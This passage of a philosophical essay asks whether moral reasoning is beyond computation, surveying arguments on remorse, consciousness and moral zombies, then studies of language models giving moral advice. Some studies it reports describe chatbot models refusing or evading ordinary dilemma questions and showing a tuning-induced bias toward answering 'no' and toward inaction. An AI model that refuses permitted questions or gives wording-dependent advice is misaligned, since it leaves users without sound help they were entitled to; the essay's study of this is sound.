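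Hal and the artificial adviser don't judge whether those values are good. If Adam had always been selfish, Hal would help him decide selfishly, though a cognitivist would say that selfish principles can be false. Still, the two examples show that a machine can take into account whose decision it is, which Sparrow's contrast with arithmetic might seem to rule out.

In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, Nikolaj Møller questions whether good advice requires moral authority in Sparrow's sense. We judge authors to be wise and compassionate from their books, without seeing their faces. A fully paralysed army veteran who speaks through a synthetic voice may still have wise things to say. Møller also imagines Henry, a shy churchgoer with a stutter, who lacks authority in his community but is an excellent judge of Christian morality. People who know this have reason to take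 his advice, so good judgement seems to be what counts.

Sparrow could fairly reply that the veteran, the authors and Henry have all lived human lives, which no app has. But Sparrow would then have to give up much of the emphasis on faces and tone of voice.

Sparrow's later work weakens the contrast with arithmetic. *The Testimony Gap* (2025), which he wrote with a colleague, argues that if we cannot hold machines responsible for their actions, that affects when their outputs can give us reasons for belief. The argument covers beliefs in general, so it seems to apply to Brian's app as well as Adam's.

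### A machine with a past

Objections to deference don't apply to a machine that makes its own moral decisions, because it isn't deferring to anyone. In this case, Sparrow has to rely on the claim that the decision would not really be the machine's own.

The hardest case for him is an imagined computer that simulates Adam's brain in full detail and controls a body that looks and moves like Adam's. The simulation has memories of riding on Zack's shoulders. When the doctors ask it what to do, it hesitates as Adam would. It reaches a decision he might have reached, and later lies awake over what it has done.

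Gaita could object that if someone switched the simulation on this morning, it has no past. It seems to remember riding on Zack's shoulders, but it was Adam who rode on them. It got whatever wisdom it appears to have all at once. Arithmetic really is different in this respect, because a calculator made this morning adds as well as an old one.

However, other abilities also depend on having a past. You can't remember a wedding you didn't attend, however vivid your impression of it, or grieve for a brother you never had. If lacking a past stops the simulation from being wise, it also stops it from remembering and grieving, which are part of thought and emotion. But lacking a past wouldn't stop it from giving the advice that Adam would give.

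The simulation would also begin to acquire a past as soon as it started running. A computer might instead simulate a person from infancy, with a body that grew up among other people. That person would have lived through every year it remembered. Gaita's argument that wisdom takes time gives no reason to think such a person could never become wise.

Sparrow allows for something close to this. He says we could justifiably attribute remorse to machines if their expressions and their place beside us in daily life gave them the same moral reality as human persons. But he suspects that by then "it would be unclear whether they were machines at all".

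That may be right about the word "machine". But the simulated person would still be running on a computer. If this person can face a moral decision, moral reasoning is not beyond computation, whatever we call the person. And if nothing with a past, an expressive face and remorse counts as a machine, then by definition machines cannot be moral, and we learn nothing from this about what computers can do.

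Sparrow also argues that no amount of output could make us certain that a machine's inner state matched its behaviour. He says we seldom wonder about this with people, because we see their feelings in their faces rather than infer them from evidence. It is not obvious why we wouldn't come to see a simulated neighbour's feelings in the same way after living next door to it for thirty years.

Sparrow also argues that we couldn't tell wise machines from foolish ones, and concludes too quickly that machines can be neither. A paralysed man who can't communicate may be sorry for something he did, though nobody around him can tell. Sparrow might reply that we can suppose this only because the man belongs to a species whose members usually show remorse. But that would be a requirement about bodies and behaviour, and engineers might meet it without any advance in what computers can compute.

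### Remorse when emotion is computable

If remorse is an emotion like any other, the sceptic's concession that computers can simulate emotion removes the last obstacle in Sparrow's argument.

Gaita would deny that remorse is only a feeling. The Dutch woman was in pain, but she had also realised what it meant to have sent three people to their deaths. On this view remorse combines an emotion with a thought, and the sceptic has granted that computers can simulate thoughts about other matters. The sceptic might reply that computers can't simulate this thought because it is a moral one. That may be true, but the argument from remorse was supposed to establish it, so it can't be a premise.

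Gogoshin suggests that moral agents may not need remorse. In people, remorse punishes bad behaviour and helps to reform it, and the prospect of guilt affects what we choose. But another kind of being might notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without feeling remorse. Koenigs and colleagues' brain-damaged patients provide a little evidence for this, since most had seriously reduced guilt but they still rejected the plainly selfish killings. Gaita might say that they remembered the rules but no longer understood what it is to wrong someone. If he is right, a machine would need remorse, but remorse is an emotion, and the sceptic has already conceded that emotion is not beyond computation.

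If a moral decision belongs to one person, that distinguishes it from a sum but not from an emotion, since nobody can grieve for Zack on Adam's behalf or fall in love for him. Pihlström (2011), in *Guilt*, discusses the worry that guilt can ultimately concern only the person who feels it, but guilt is itself an emotion. Howell finds it odd to defer to others about beauty as well as morality, for example by asserting that plaid looks great on plaid when you can't see it yourself. Gaita compares moral speech with poetry, and says that morality is not the only subject in which understanding requires a depth that comes from living.

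A sceptic could still say that the simulated Adam would only act remorseful and feel nothing. The same doubt would apply to its grief if Zack died.

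## Consciousness and acting for moral reasons

If the simulated Adam feels nothing when Zack dies, several philosophers would conclude that it cannot make moral judgements. They think morality requires phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of a mental state, such as the pain a cook feels on touching a hot pan, which a thermometer lacks when it registers heat. Unlike the Chinese Room, which concerned whether programs can understand anything, these arguments depend on whether anything feels good or bad to the machine, so they could succeed even if programs do understand stories.

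### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies the idea to ethics. Moral zombies would give to charity and betray their friends just as people do, but would never feel empathy, guilt or shame. Véliz thinks that we can imagine such creatures, but that they could not be moral agents:

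1. A moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons, or it could not be responsible for what it does.
2. A consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to them.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain.
4. Moral zombies cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. So moral zombies are not moral agents, and nor is any machine without feelings.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is only following an instruction, because it does not know what aching arms feel like. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

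Véliz supports the third premise by describing how people make decisions. We imagine what an action would do to others, and our stomachs contract at the thought of injuring someone. We need some idea of what pain is like, but we needn't have felt every kind, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. This is a plausible description of people, but it does not show that only feeling could make a consideration matter.

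Véliz also claims that Moor's explicit ethical agents, which can identify ethical problems and work out what to do, would have to be full ethical agents, and therefore conscious. Her own thought experiment makes this hard to accept, because if we can imagine a moral zombie, we can imagine moral competence without feeling. By definition, a moral zombie says and does whatever a person would. It would notice that the woman was in pain, explain why it shouldn't stand on her foot, and apologise.

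She answers that engineers may never build a machine that fully matches us in this way, because a program can follow only rough substitutes for moral reasons. A program whose rule is never to make people cry would not vaccinate children. But this objection applies to hand-written rules, and a simulation of a nurse would vaccinate the children if the nurse would.

Véliz accepts a more lenient standard for intelligence. If a program counts how often Shakespeare used a word, we don't care whether it feels awe at his language. She thinks we should care what is inside a machine that makes moral decisions, because when somebody is harmed we need to know whom to blame, and blaming the machine would let its designers escape blame. This is a good reason to be cautious about calling a machine responsible, but it does not explain why reasoning about right and wrong should need feeling when reasoning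 about other subjects does not.

### Deliberation, punishment and moral emotion

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from the idea that moral agents are accountable for their behaviour. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be accountable, a being must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong.
2. Choosing freely and knowing right from wrong involve deliberation and understanding, which require consciousness.
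3. Praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.
4. So only conscious beings can be moral agents.

Himma divides knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities. A moral agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to deserve it. It must also recognise which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to a person. Himma acknowledges that this list does not mention consciousness, but thinks it reasonable to say that each ability presupposes it.

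The second premise applies to all deliberation, not just moral deliberation. If deliberation requires consciousness, then so does deliberating about which train to catch, and the sceptic has granted that computers can do that. The third premise does concern moral practices, but specifically how other people can sensibly treat an agent. Someone incapable of shame might be hard to reform but still able to work out that he had acted wrongly.

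Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, present Himma's position as the standard view and then explore an alternative. They compare a toaster whose designers gave it a warning light with an imaginary toaster that turns on its light because it has concluded that it ought to warn people. They consider even the second toaster too limited to count as a moral agent, but suggest that a system that could weigh conflicting principles and make well-grounded decisions in a wide range of new cases might be a limited moral agent, even without consciousness. They admit that such a system might only appear to deliberate. They add that we might have no duties towards it, because on their view only conscious beings have interests that count morally.

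Another argument concerns the concept of moral wrongness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, attributes it to the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, who put it forward in 2016:

1. To use the concept of moral wrongness correctly, one must know when certain emotions are appropriate.
2. Nobody can fully know this without having felt those emotions.
3. So a being that has never felt them does not fully grasp what "morally wrong" means.

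Rodogno compares moral wrongness with the colour red. A blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light from whatever she touches could draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she could not grasp why some colours seem calm or cheerful, because that depends on how they look. Someone without moral emotions would miss part of morality in the same way.

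If this is right, it probably applies to more than morality. Calling a joke funny or a dog frightening also seems to involve thinking that amusement or fear is appropriate. A computer that could not grasp "wrong" for Rodogno's reason would then have trouble with "funny" and "frightening" too, so the sceptic could not grant that it has all of ordinary thought and language.

None of the three arguments shows that a computer could not be conscious. Véliz accepts that robots might one day have their own values if they could feel, which she thinks may require a body. To conclude that moral judgement is beyond computation, a sceptic would also need an argument, like Harnad's, that programs cannot produce feeling.

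### The sociopathic soldier

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argued that machines cannot exercise moral judgement because it cannot be put into rules, also argue that it is not enough to do the right thing for the wrong reasons, or for no reason. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, which criticises this second argument, explains that they intend it to apply even to weapons that make moral decisions as well as people do.

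They imagine a soldier who is a sociopath. He does not enjoy hurting people, but he never treats the fact that an action would hurt someone as a reason against it. His country is fighting a just war, and he obeys the rules of war, so he kills only people whom a good soldier might also have killed. Purves and his colleagues expect us to be uneasy about sending him to fight. They accept that armies can't keep out every sociopath, but think it would be much worse to recruit large numbers of them as a matter of policy. Using autonomous weapons, they argue, would be like adopting that policy:

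1. There is a moral objection to leaving decisions about killing to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Machines cannot act for reasons.
3. So there is a moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill.

The second premise depends on what it takes to act for a reason. Suppose a medic runs to a wounded man. On one common account, she acts for a reason if she wants to save him, believes she can, and runs because of this desire and belief. T. M. Scanlon's account requires her to regard the man's wound as counting in favour of running, an attitude much like a belief. Mark Schroeder adds that a reason must strike her as important in a way that makes her find herself thinking about it. Purves and his colleagues deny that machines can have any of these attitudes.

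If they are right, a machine cannot act for non-moral reasons either. A program could not choose a road because it was shorter, since it would have no desire to arrive early and no belief about the road. A computer simulating the medic would have states that played the roles of her desire and belief. Searle and Chalmers disagree about whether those states would be a real desire and a real belief, and the answer does not depend on whether the reason is moral.

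The sociopath is also a poor comparison for that simulation. He is a human being with beliefs, desires and presumably feelings, but other people's pain does not influence what he does, whereas the wounded man's pain would strongly influence what the simulated medic does. We may well want decisions about killing to depend on the right considerations, and the soldier's case supports that, but it does not show that the decision-maker must also feel something.

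Purves and his colleagues accept that their objection could be outweighed, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They have therefore given a reason against using such machines, but haven't proved that machines cannot reason morally. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, reaches a similar practical conclusion without relying on consciousness. She argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and cannot act intentionally. If we delegate moral decisions to them, what should be an action becomes mere behaviour, which she thinks is wrong even if the results are accurate.

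### A moral agent without feelings

Semler nevertheless thinks that a machine without phenomenal consciousness could be a moral agent. She asks us to imagine helping to build a robot that can have any ability except phenomenal consciousness, and argues that it could still have four capacities that moral agency requires. The robot would need access consciousness, which means that information it holds is available for memory and reasoning, but a zombie would have this too.

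One of the four capacities is intentional action, which on the usual theory results from beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these need not involve any feeling. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard because she wants to share what she knows, and neither desire need come with a feeling. Some theories define desire by the pleasure of getting what one wants. Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the desire and the pleasure are different things.

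Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious of many other things, so a critic could say that their unfelt states count as beliefs and desires only because they belong to conscious people. But on that view, no unfeeling computer could believe that Switzerland is a country, and the sceptic would again have to stop granting that computers can think.

The second capacity is having moral concepts. Semler points out that feeling is irrelevant to the concept of subtraction and to some concepts that matter in ethics, such as democracy and equality. Other concepts are connected with feeling but do not depend on it. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can know what it is and that it is rough. Likewise, someone can understand promises without having felt the hurt of a broken one.

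Pain is a harder case, because how it feels seems to be the most important thing about it. Semler replies that we also have a concept of pain that we apply to other people, whose pain we do not feel. Her robot would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations and fulfil them.

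Semler answers Rodogno in a similar way. The blind woman has the concept of red, even if she doesn't know everything about it. She can learn that blue calms people, and learn from neuroscience why. Semler thinks Rodogno requires too much, since nobody has a complete grasp of any concept.

A critic might ask how the robot knows that causing pain is bad. If somebody had to tell it, it would resemble Howell's Urkel, who knows moral theory but has to ask Google whether unnecessary pain is bad. Having to ask would be a serious weakness in a robot that got its morality from a list. A simulation of an ordinary person would not have to ask, because it would reproduce whatever leads that person to say that pain is bad, including the effects of having been hurt as a child.

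Semler divides the third capacity, responding to moral reasons, into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a short route, where he would injure a bystander, or a longer one, where he would hurt nobody. He has to notice the possible injury, treat it as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his plan because of it. A robot could do all this without feeling anything about the bystander.

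Véliz would object that an agent must feel the pull of a reason. Semler replies that people usually respond to reasons this way, but not every agent must. People sometimes make moral decisions with detachment, and we do not conclude that they were insensitive to the reasons. Feelings can also mislead. She cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has claimed that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they would not be frightened or frustrated.

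For the fourth capacity, moral understanding, Semler uses Hills's six abilities, such as explaining in your own words why an act is wrong and applying the explanation to a similar case. None of the six is described in terms of feeling. Semler also argues that people can understand experiences they have not had. A man can see why it matters that a woman is mistreated at work, and someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

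These examples are less persuasive against Véliz, who requires only some experience of pleasure and pain. Everyone in them has felt pain and may rely on that experience when thinking about the octopus. Semler admits this, and describes her claim as partly speculative because no being is known to have moral understanding without any consciousness. She concludes that her opponents must explain why a small amount of feeling would make such a difference. A simulation that gave the same explanations as a person would at least have Hills's six abilities, whether or not it felt anything.

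### Motivation without feeling

A robot with all four capacities might still have no motive to do what it judged right. Like Hume, Véliz thinks beliefs alone cannot move us to act morally, which was one of the three claims in Smith's problem about motivation. She thinks that whatever else is needed must be felt. Semler replies that people do not always act to get good feelings or avoid bad ones. They sometimes help others simply because it is right, or for the other person's sake. Semler's robot could likewise want others to be well off. It might even be less selfish than we are, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires.

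The reply shows that a feeling need not be the goal of a moral action. Véliz could agree, but say that only a being that can feel can want someone else to be well off. The dispute then depends on what a desire is. Semler prefers an account on which a desire is whatever works together with beliefs to produce action, and a computer can have a state that does this. If a desire has to involve feeling, an unfeeling machine would have no desires at all, including non-moral ones such as the desire to catch a train.

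Philosophers have a similar disagreement about responsibility. Neil Levy thinks access consciousness is the only kind that responsibility requires, but Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, argues against him. Semler accepts that her argument will not convince people who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, as P. F. Strawson did.

### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths seem to offer a test of whether acting for moral reasons requires feeling. They can be highly intelligent, but typically show little guilt or sympathy. According to Véliz, they can report what other people think is right and wrong, but have no moral convictions of their own. Levy argues that they are not full moral agents, because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. Véliz infers that general intelligence does not guarantee moral agency, and that making machines more intelligent therefore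 might not make them moral agents.

Researchers disagree about whether psychopaths know what is morally wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths were worse than other offenders at distinguishing moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a version of the task in 2012, designed to discourage answers meant only to make a good impression, the prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. This fits the view that many psychopaths know what is wrong but are not moved by it.

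It is also unclear which deficit matters for moral agency. In Semler's account, Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agency depends on sharing other people's feelings rather than working out what they are. She says that psychopaths are good at working out feelings but poor at sharing them, while autistic people are the reverse. Jeanette Kennett drew the opposite conclusion from autism. She thought that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate and judge morally, and argued that empathy therefore cannot be necessary for moral agency. Semler suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or that their problems with governing their own behaviour may explain more than their lack of sympathy does.

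Psychopaths also have feelings, so they are not moral zombies. Véliz replies that feeling may be necessary for moral agency without being sufficient. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that feeling less pain may contribute to their indifference to the pain of others. That is possible, but the correlation could also arise because callousness raises pain tolerance or because something else causes both.

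Even if a lack of sympathy explains psychopaths' behaviour, the evidence cannot separate the feeling of sympathy from its effects. When most people see someone in distress, their attention shifts, their bodies react, and they become less willing to continue hurting that person. These effects are weaker in psychopaths. A computer could simulate either response. To test whether the feeling is necessary, we would have to compare two people who respond to distress in exactly the same way, only one of whom feels anything, and no experiment has done this.

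### Felt emotion and functional emotion

The difference between what an emotion does and how it feels creates a problem for the sceptic, who has granted that emotion is not beyond computation. A person's fear of a dog directs their attention to it, makes their heart race, creates an urge to get away and leaves a memory that makes them more careful next time. These effects are the function of fear, but fear also feels unpleasant. The sceptic may have meant to concede only the function of emotion, or its feeling as well.

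If the sceptic concedes that a computer can feel emotions, then it can have unpleasant experiences, which Véliz says a moral agent needs. It could also feel the shame that Himma mentions and the moral emotions that Rodogno requires. Consciousness would then be no obstacle to computing moral judgement.

If the sceptic concedes only the function of emotion, a computer can reproduce everything fear does without feeling afraid, and it can do the same with guilt. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots, which will sometimes make mistakes, should be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them properly. A robot could do this with a mechanism that detected blame and made it less likely to repeat the mistake, which is much of what guilt does in people. Something may well be missing from this kind of guilt, but the same thing is missing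 from the computer's fear. Consciousness would therefore not distinguish moral judgement from emotion, because the sceptic would not have conceded the whole of emotion either.

The sceptic could try to avoid this dilemma by saying that feeling is essential to moral judgement but not to emotion. For a cognitivist, the opposite is more plausible, because a moral judgement is a belief and people hold many beliefs without feeling anything. You can believe that slavery is wrong while thinking about lunch, or even while asleep. It is much stranger to say that someone is terrified but feels nothing.

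A sceptic could instead argue that computers can have simple feelings, such as fear, but not moral ones, such as guilt. The sceptic would then have to say what guilt includes that no computation could produce. As with Gaita's account of remorse, it is not enough to say that guilt adds a moral thought to a painful feeling. The sceptic also cannot limit computers to neutral experiences, like seeing a square, because fear is unpleasant.

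A more consistent sceptic could say that emotion and morality both require feeling, while arithmetic, language and other thought do not. This position is reasonable if computers cannot feel, but it gives up the claim that morality alone is beyond computation. A cognitivist who holds it still has to explain why moral beliefs require feeling when other beliefs do not.

The best way between the two options appeals to responsibility. A sceptic might say that a machine needs no feelings to do what fear does, but that nobody can be accountable for a wrong without being able to suffer for it. Accountability is part of morality but not of fear, so consciousness would matter to morality in a way it does not matter to functional fear. This resembles Himma's point about punishment, and it may be true. Even Semler, in her thesis, thinks a moral agent without consciousness could not play some roles in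 the moral community. But the argument would show only that an unfeeling machine could not be a full moral agent. A cognitivist could accept this and still hold that such a machine could work out whether the engineer should send the lorry across the bridge.

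## How language models handle moral questions

Nobody can yet simulate a whole human brain, so the simulated Adam and the simulated medic remain imaginary, but people already ask language models moral questions. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them much as Guarini's network does, though on a far larger scale, and turns the result back into text. All of these steps are computable, and none involves copying a brain. So if a model reasons well about some moral question, we can conclude, without relying on the simulation premise, that a computer can reason that well.

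### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described Delphi, a program that judges everyday actions. They started with a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements gathered from large numbers of people. Delphi's answers depended on context. It called throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. It also called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong, although nobody had written a rule about bears with an exception for children in danger.

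Delphi gave the same judgement as people on 92.8% of the examples that Jiang and colleagues had kept out of its training. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI without this special training, did so on 60.2%. Both were neural networks, so GPT-3's lower score probably had more to do with training than with any limit on what such programs can compute.

An answer counted as "correct" in this test if it agreed with the people who supplied the judgements, so Delphi got credit for repeating any prejudice they shared. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi was prone to bias and inconsistency. They describe it as a model of what people think is right, which in Frank and Klincewicz's terms makes it a weather model rather than a moral microscope. Jiang and colleagues compare their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's moral judgements.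 Rawls later added principles of justice that could correct those judgements, but Delphi had nothing similar.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) rejects the description of Delphi as a model of what people think, and calls it "an inconsistent model of normative ethics", meaning ethics that tells people what to do. Delphi answered "It's wrong" rather than "Most people would call this wrong", so someone who wanted advice could easily take it as advice. The paper also objects to scoring a machine on ethics, on the grounds that ethical inquiry is a social and cultural achievement and "not a test to be passed".

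A cognitivist should accept the first criticism, since a popular moral belief can be false. But people who learn their morality from their neighbours can pick up popular mistakes too. The second criticism may be right about inquiry as a whole, but it doesn't distinguish machines from individual people, who also contribute to inquiries, such as science, that none of them could complete alone.

### Students, a columnist and two chatbots

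Predicting a crowd's verdict on a one-line description is a fairly low standard, and later studies asked people to compare longer answers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers from 68 philosophy undergraduates.

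Before they knew a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational than the students', though not more compassionate. Aharoni and colleagues then told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Four in five participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed to pass for human, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

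About 70% of participants mentioned word choice as a difference between the passages, and the same proportion mentioned length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, argues that GPT-4's writing style explains why people thought its moral reasoning was better. This is plausible because most of the questions were easy. Nearly everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so the raters had little to compare except how well each passage explained why.

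*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used harder questions and did more to control for style. The researchers took 20 dilemmas from readers of The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. The newspaper published all of them after the version of GPT-4 in the study was released, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of his other replies as an example of style.

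The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Some rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's average was about 0.1 points higher than Appiah's, which was not a significant difference. Others saw both replies to a dilemma and chose the more useful one, picking GPT-4's 57% of the time overall. The figure was 59.6% for the online group, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the students, and only the online group's preference was statistically significant. Only 11 experts made these choices, too few to show that experts in general would find the two equally useful.

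Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a stronger result for GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 online raters judged its advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns in that study may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model might have seen them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a more basic objection, telling Scientific American that it was wrongheaded to trust the average opinion of people casually rating an answer over the judgement of someone who had thought about it long and hard.

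Marcus is right that the ratings don't show that GPT-4o's advice was correct. But we have no list of correct answers to check Appiah's advice against either. People consider him a good adviser because they have read his advice and found it thoughtful, which is roughly how the raters assessed the models. So the studies are some evidence that models give good moral advice by the ordinary standards we apply to one another, though they can't show how closely those standards match the moral truth.

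In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues studied how much the source of advice matters to people. Of those who had seen only the dilemmas, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human expert than an AI. When other participants read both replies labelled by author, 53.2% preferred the human. Without the labels, 46.3% did. The labels can't affect whether the advice is correct, because they don't change the advice. Sparrow could still say that people are right to care about them, because moral authority depends on who is speaking.

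### Answers that change with the wording

A reader who rates one answer at a time can't tell whether the model would have said the opposite to a slightly different question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) looked for such inconsistencies. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes its four studies.

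In the first, 285 Americans and four language models responded to 22 problems. Nine involved a conflict between self-interest and the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than the people in these. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work. In these the models strongly preferred doing nothing, even when acting might have helped more people. People often have this bias too, but the models' was stronger.

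The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, a bias the people didn't have. A model with this bias might say no both when an employee asks "Should I report my manager?" and when the employee asks "Should I keep quiet about it?" If those are the only options, at least one answer is bad advice, even if we can't tell which.

Cheung and colleagues found both biases again when they reworded the dilemmas and compared the models with 474 new participants. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), reports the same result for everyday problems from Reddit, with 491 more participants, so the inconsistency was not limited to unusual cases.

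The fourth study looked for the cause of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. The first had learned only from large amounts of text. The second had further training to make it a good chatbot, and the third had further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong biases. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they came from efforts to make the model behave in ways that the company and its users liked. If so, the biases don't reflect a limit on what a program can do, since programs of the same design with different training largely avoided them.

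Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' choices in moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral preferences were unreliable. This applies both to claims that models agree with people and to claims that they don't.

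A model may also answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that researchers asked two OpenAI models for advice on the trolley and footbridge dilemmas 1,000 times each, and that some of the answers were evasive or were refusals to help.

| Model | Trolley: divert it | Trolley: do not | Footbridge: push | Footbridge: do not |
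|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% |
| o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% | 19.4% |

GPT-4o's answers, like most people's, supported diverting a trolley more than pushing a man. *A moral Turing test* reports that the answers of two older OpenAI models, tested on dilemmas from Greene's work, also shifted as people's do when a harm was made more or less personal. But GPT-4o gave each answer to the trolley case hundreds of times. Some variation would be natural in a simulation of a person, who might also have reached a different verdict on another day. It is more worrying in an adviser, because if the trolley case has a right answer, many of those answers were wrong.

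*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* compared ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet with people. The models sometimes replied that, as AIs, they had no moral preferences, and the researchers then asked them to choose one of the options anyway. This makes the results harder to interpret, because these choices may not match the advice the models would normally give.

### Marking the reasoning

A model could reach a good verdict for a bad reason, so some researchers now examine the reasoning as well. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier tests for focusing on verdicts, using ready-made scenarios with the morally important facts already highlighted, and rarely checking whether a model recognises that it needs more information. Graff's care robot would have to identify the important facts itself and recognise when it needed more, because nobody would tell it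 that the patient's daughter was overbearing, and it might have to find out before telephoning her.

*MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal as a kindness, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the rules on reporting. For each scenario, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. Each of the 23,018 criteria has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential.

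Another language model checks which criteria each answer meets, and its decisions agreed fairly well with those of human experts. The criteria are meant to allow for different conclusions. To test this, the researchers asked experts to write good arguments for opposing conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which was not a significant difference. Full marks is a very high standard, since even experts who wrote about 500 words on each case averaged only about half.

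The researchers tested 14 models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. They graded the models' "thinking traces", the working a model writes before its final answer. On average, the traces met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically against each other. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, but the results for individual models average 47.9%.) In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who relied on the tutor might stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament.

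The scores were also almost unrelated to the same models' results on tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The correlations were between −0.245 and 0.216, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation. A sceptic might take this as evidence that moral reasoning is a different kind of activity that computers are bad at.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scores may depend partly on how much a model writes. Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same company, and *MoReBench* suggests that this is because larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For several companies' models, the markers saw only a summary of the reasoning. Even if the two abilities are unrelated, both could still be computable. Someone can be good at algebra and bad at planning a journey, and computers can do both. The best model in the test,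 which is a computer program, met 65.1% of the criteria for logical weighing.

A smaller set of 150 scenarios tested whether models could reason according to a particular moral theory. The models averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics, 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics, and 56.7% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements that would benefit self-interested people. The low score for Aristotle doesn't clearly support Groff and Symons, who think his practical wisdom is beyond programs, because the models did slightly worse on Gauthier's theory, which doesn't require practical wisdom. *MoReBench* suggests that the models did better on Kant and Bentham because more has been written about them, or because of how companies train models.

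*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. For example, a model might tell a nurse to check a dose again because too much of the drug could kill the patient, or only because warnings often follow the word "dose" in its training data.

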